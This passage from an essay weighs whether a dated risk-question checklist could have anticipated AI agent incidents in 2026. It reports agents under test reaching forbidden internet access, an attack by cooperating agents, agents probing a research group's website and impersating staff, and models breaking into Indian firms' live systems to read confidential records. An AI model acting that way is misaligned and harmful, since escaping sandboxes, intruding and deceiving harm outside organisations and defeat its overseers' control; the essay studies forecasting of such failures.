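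A workshop might have raised the question of cooperating agents, because an OpenAI team had seen message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related failure on 5 July did not understand its significance, and the tests resumed two days later. If someone from the team that saw the May activity had met with the people who ran the sandboxes on 6 July, the question might have been obvious. The "probably not" in the table applies to an ordinary team in April, without that knowledge.

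### Why hindsight flatters the method

The invented prompt list has a category for several agents interacting, but anyone who drew up a list after August 2026 would have included one, so the list's coverage of the Hugging Face attack proves nothing. The older headings are a fairer test, though it is still easy to find a heading that fits an event that has already happened, especially when one of them is "unspecified".

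Hindsight also doesn't show how a team would have ranked the question. A workshop might produce 200 questions about a set of agents and rank the one that mattered near the bottom. The people who studied the attack most closely did not find it predictable, and one investigator titled her account of it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

A better test is to date the list and compare it with incidents that come to light afterwards. Suppose the leader had finished the checklist in September. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that in October agents in another organisation's evaluation probed the group's website and impersonated staff. The heading "effects on outsiders" would have covered the probing, but the team would have anticipated the impersonation only if somebody had written a question about deception under that heading.

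The comparison has to continue for months, because the victims often don't know what has happened. India's cybersecurity agency said in October that AI models under test had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. According to Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026), none of the organisations had detected the intrusion, and the AI company reported it in every case. If the invented team had listed "the other company would notice" as a safeguard, it would have had to mark that answer "unknown" at best.
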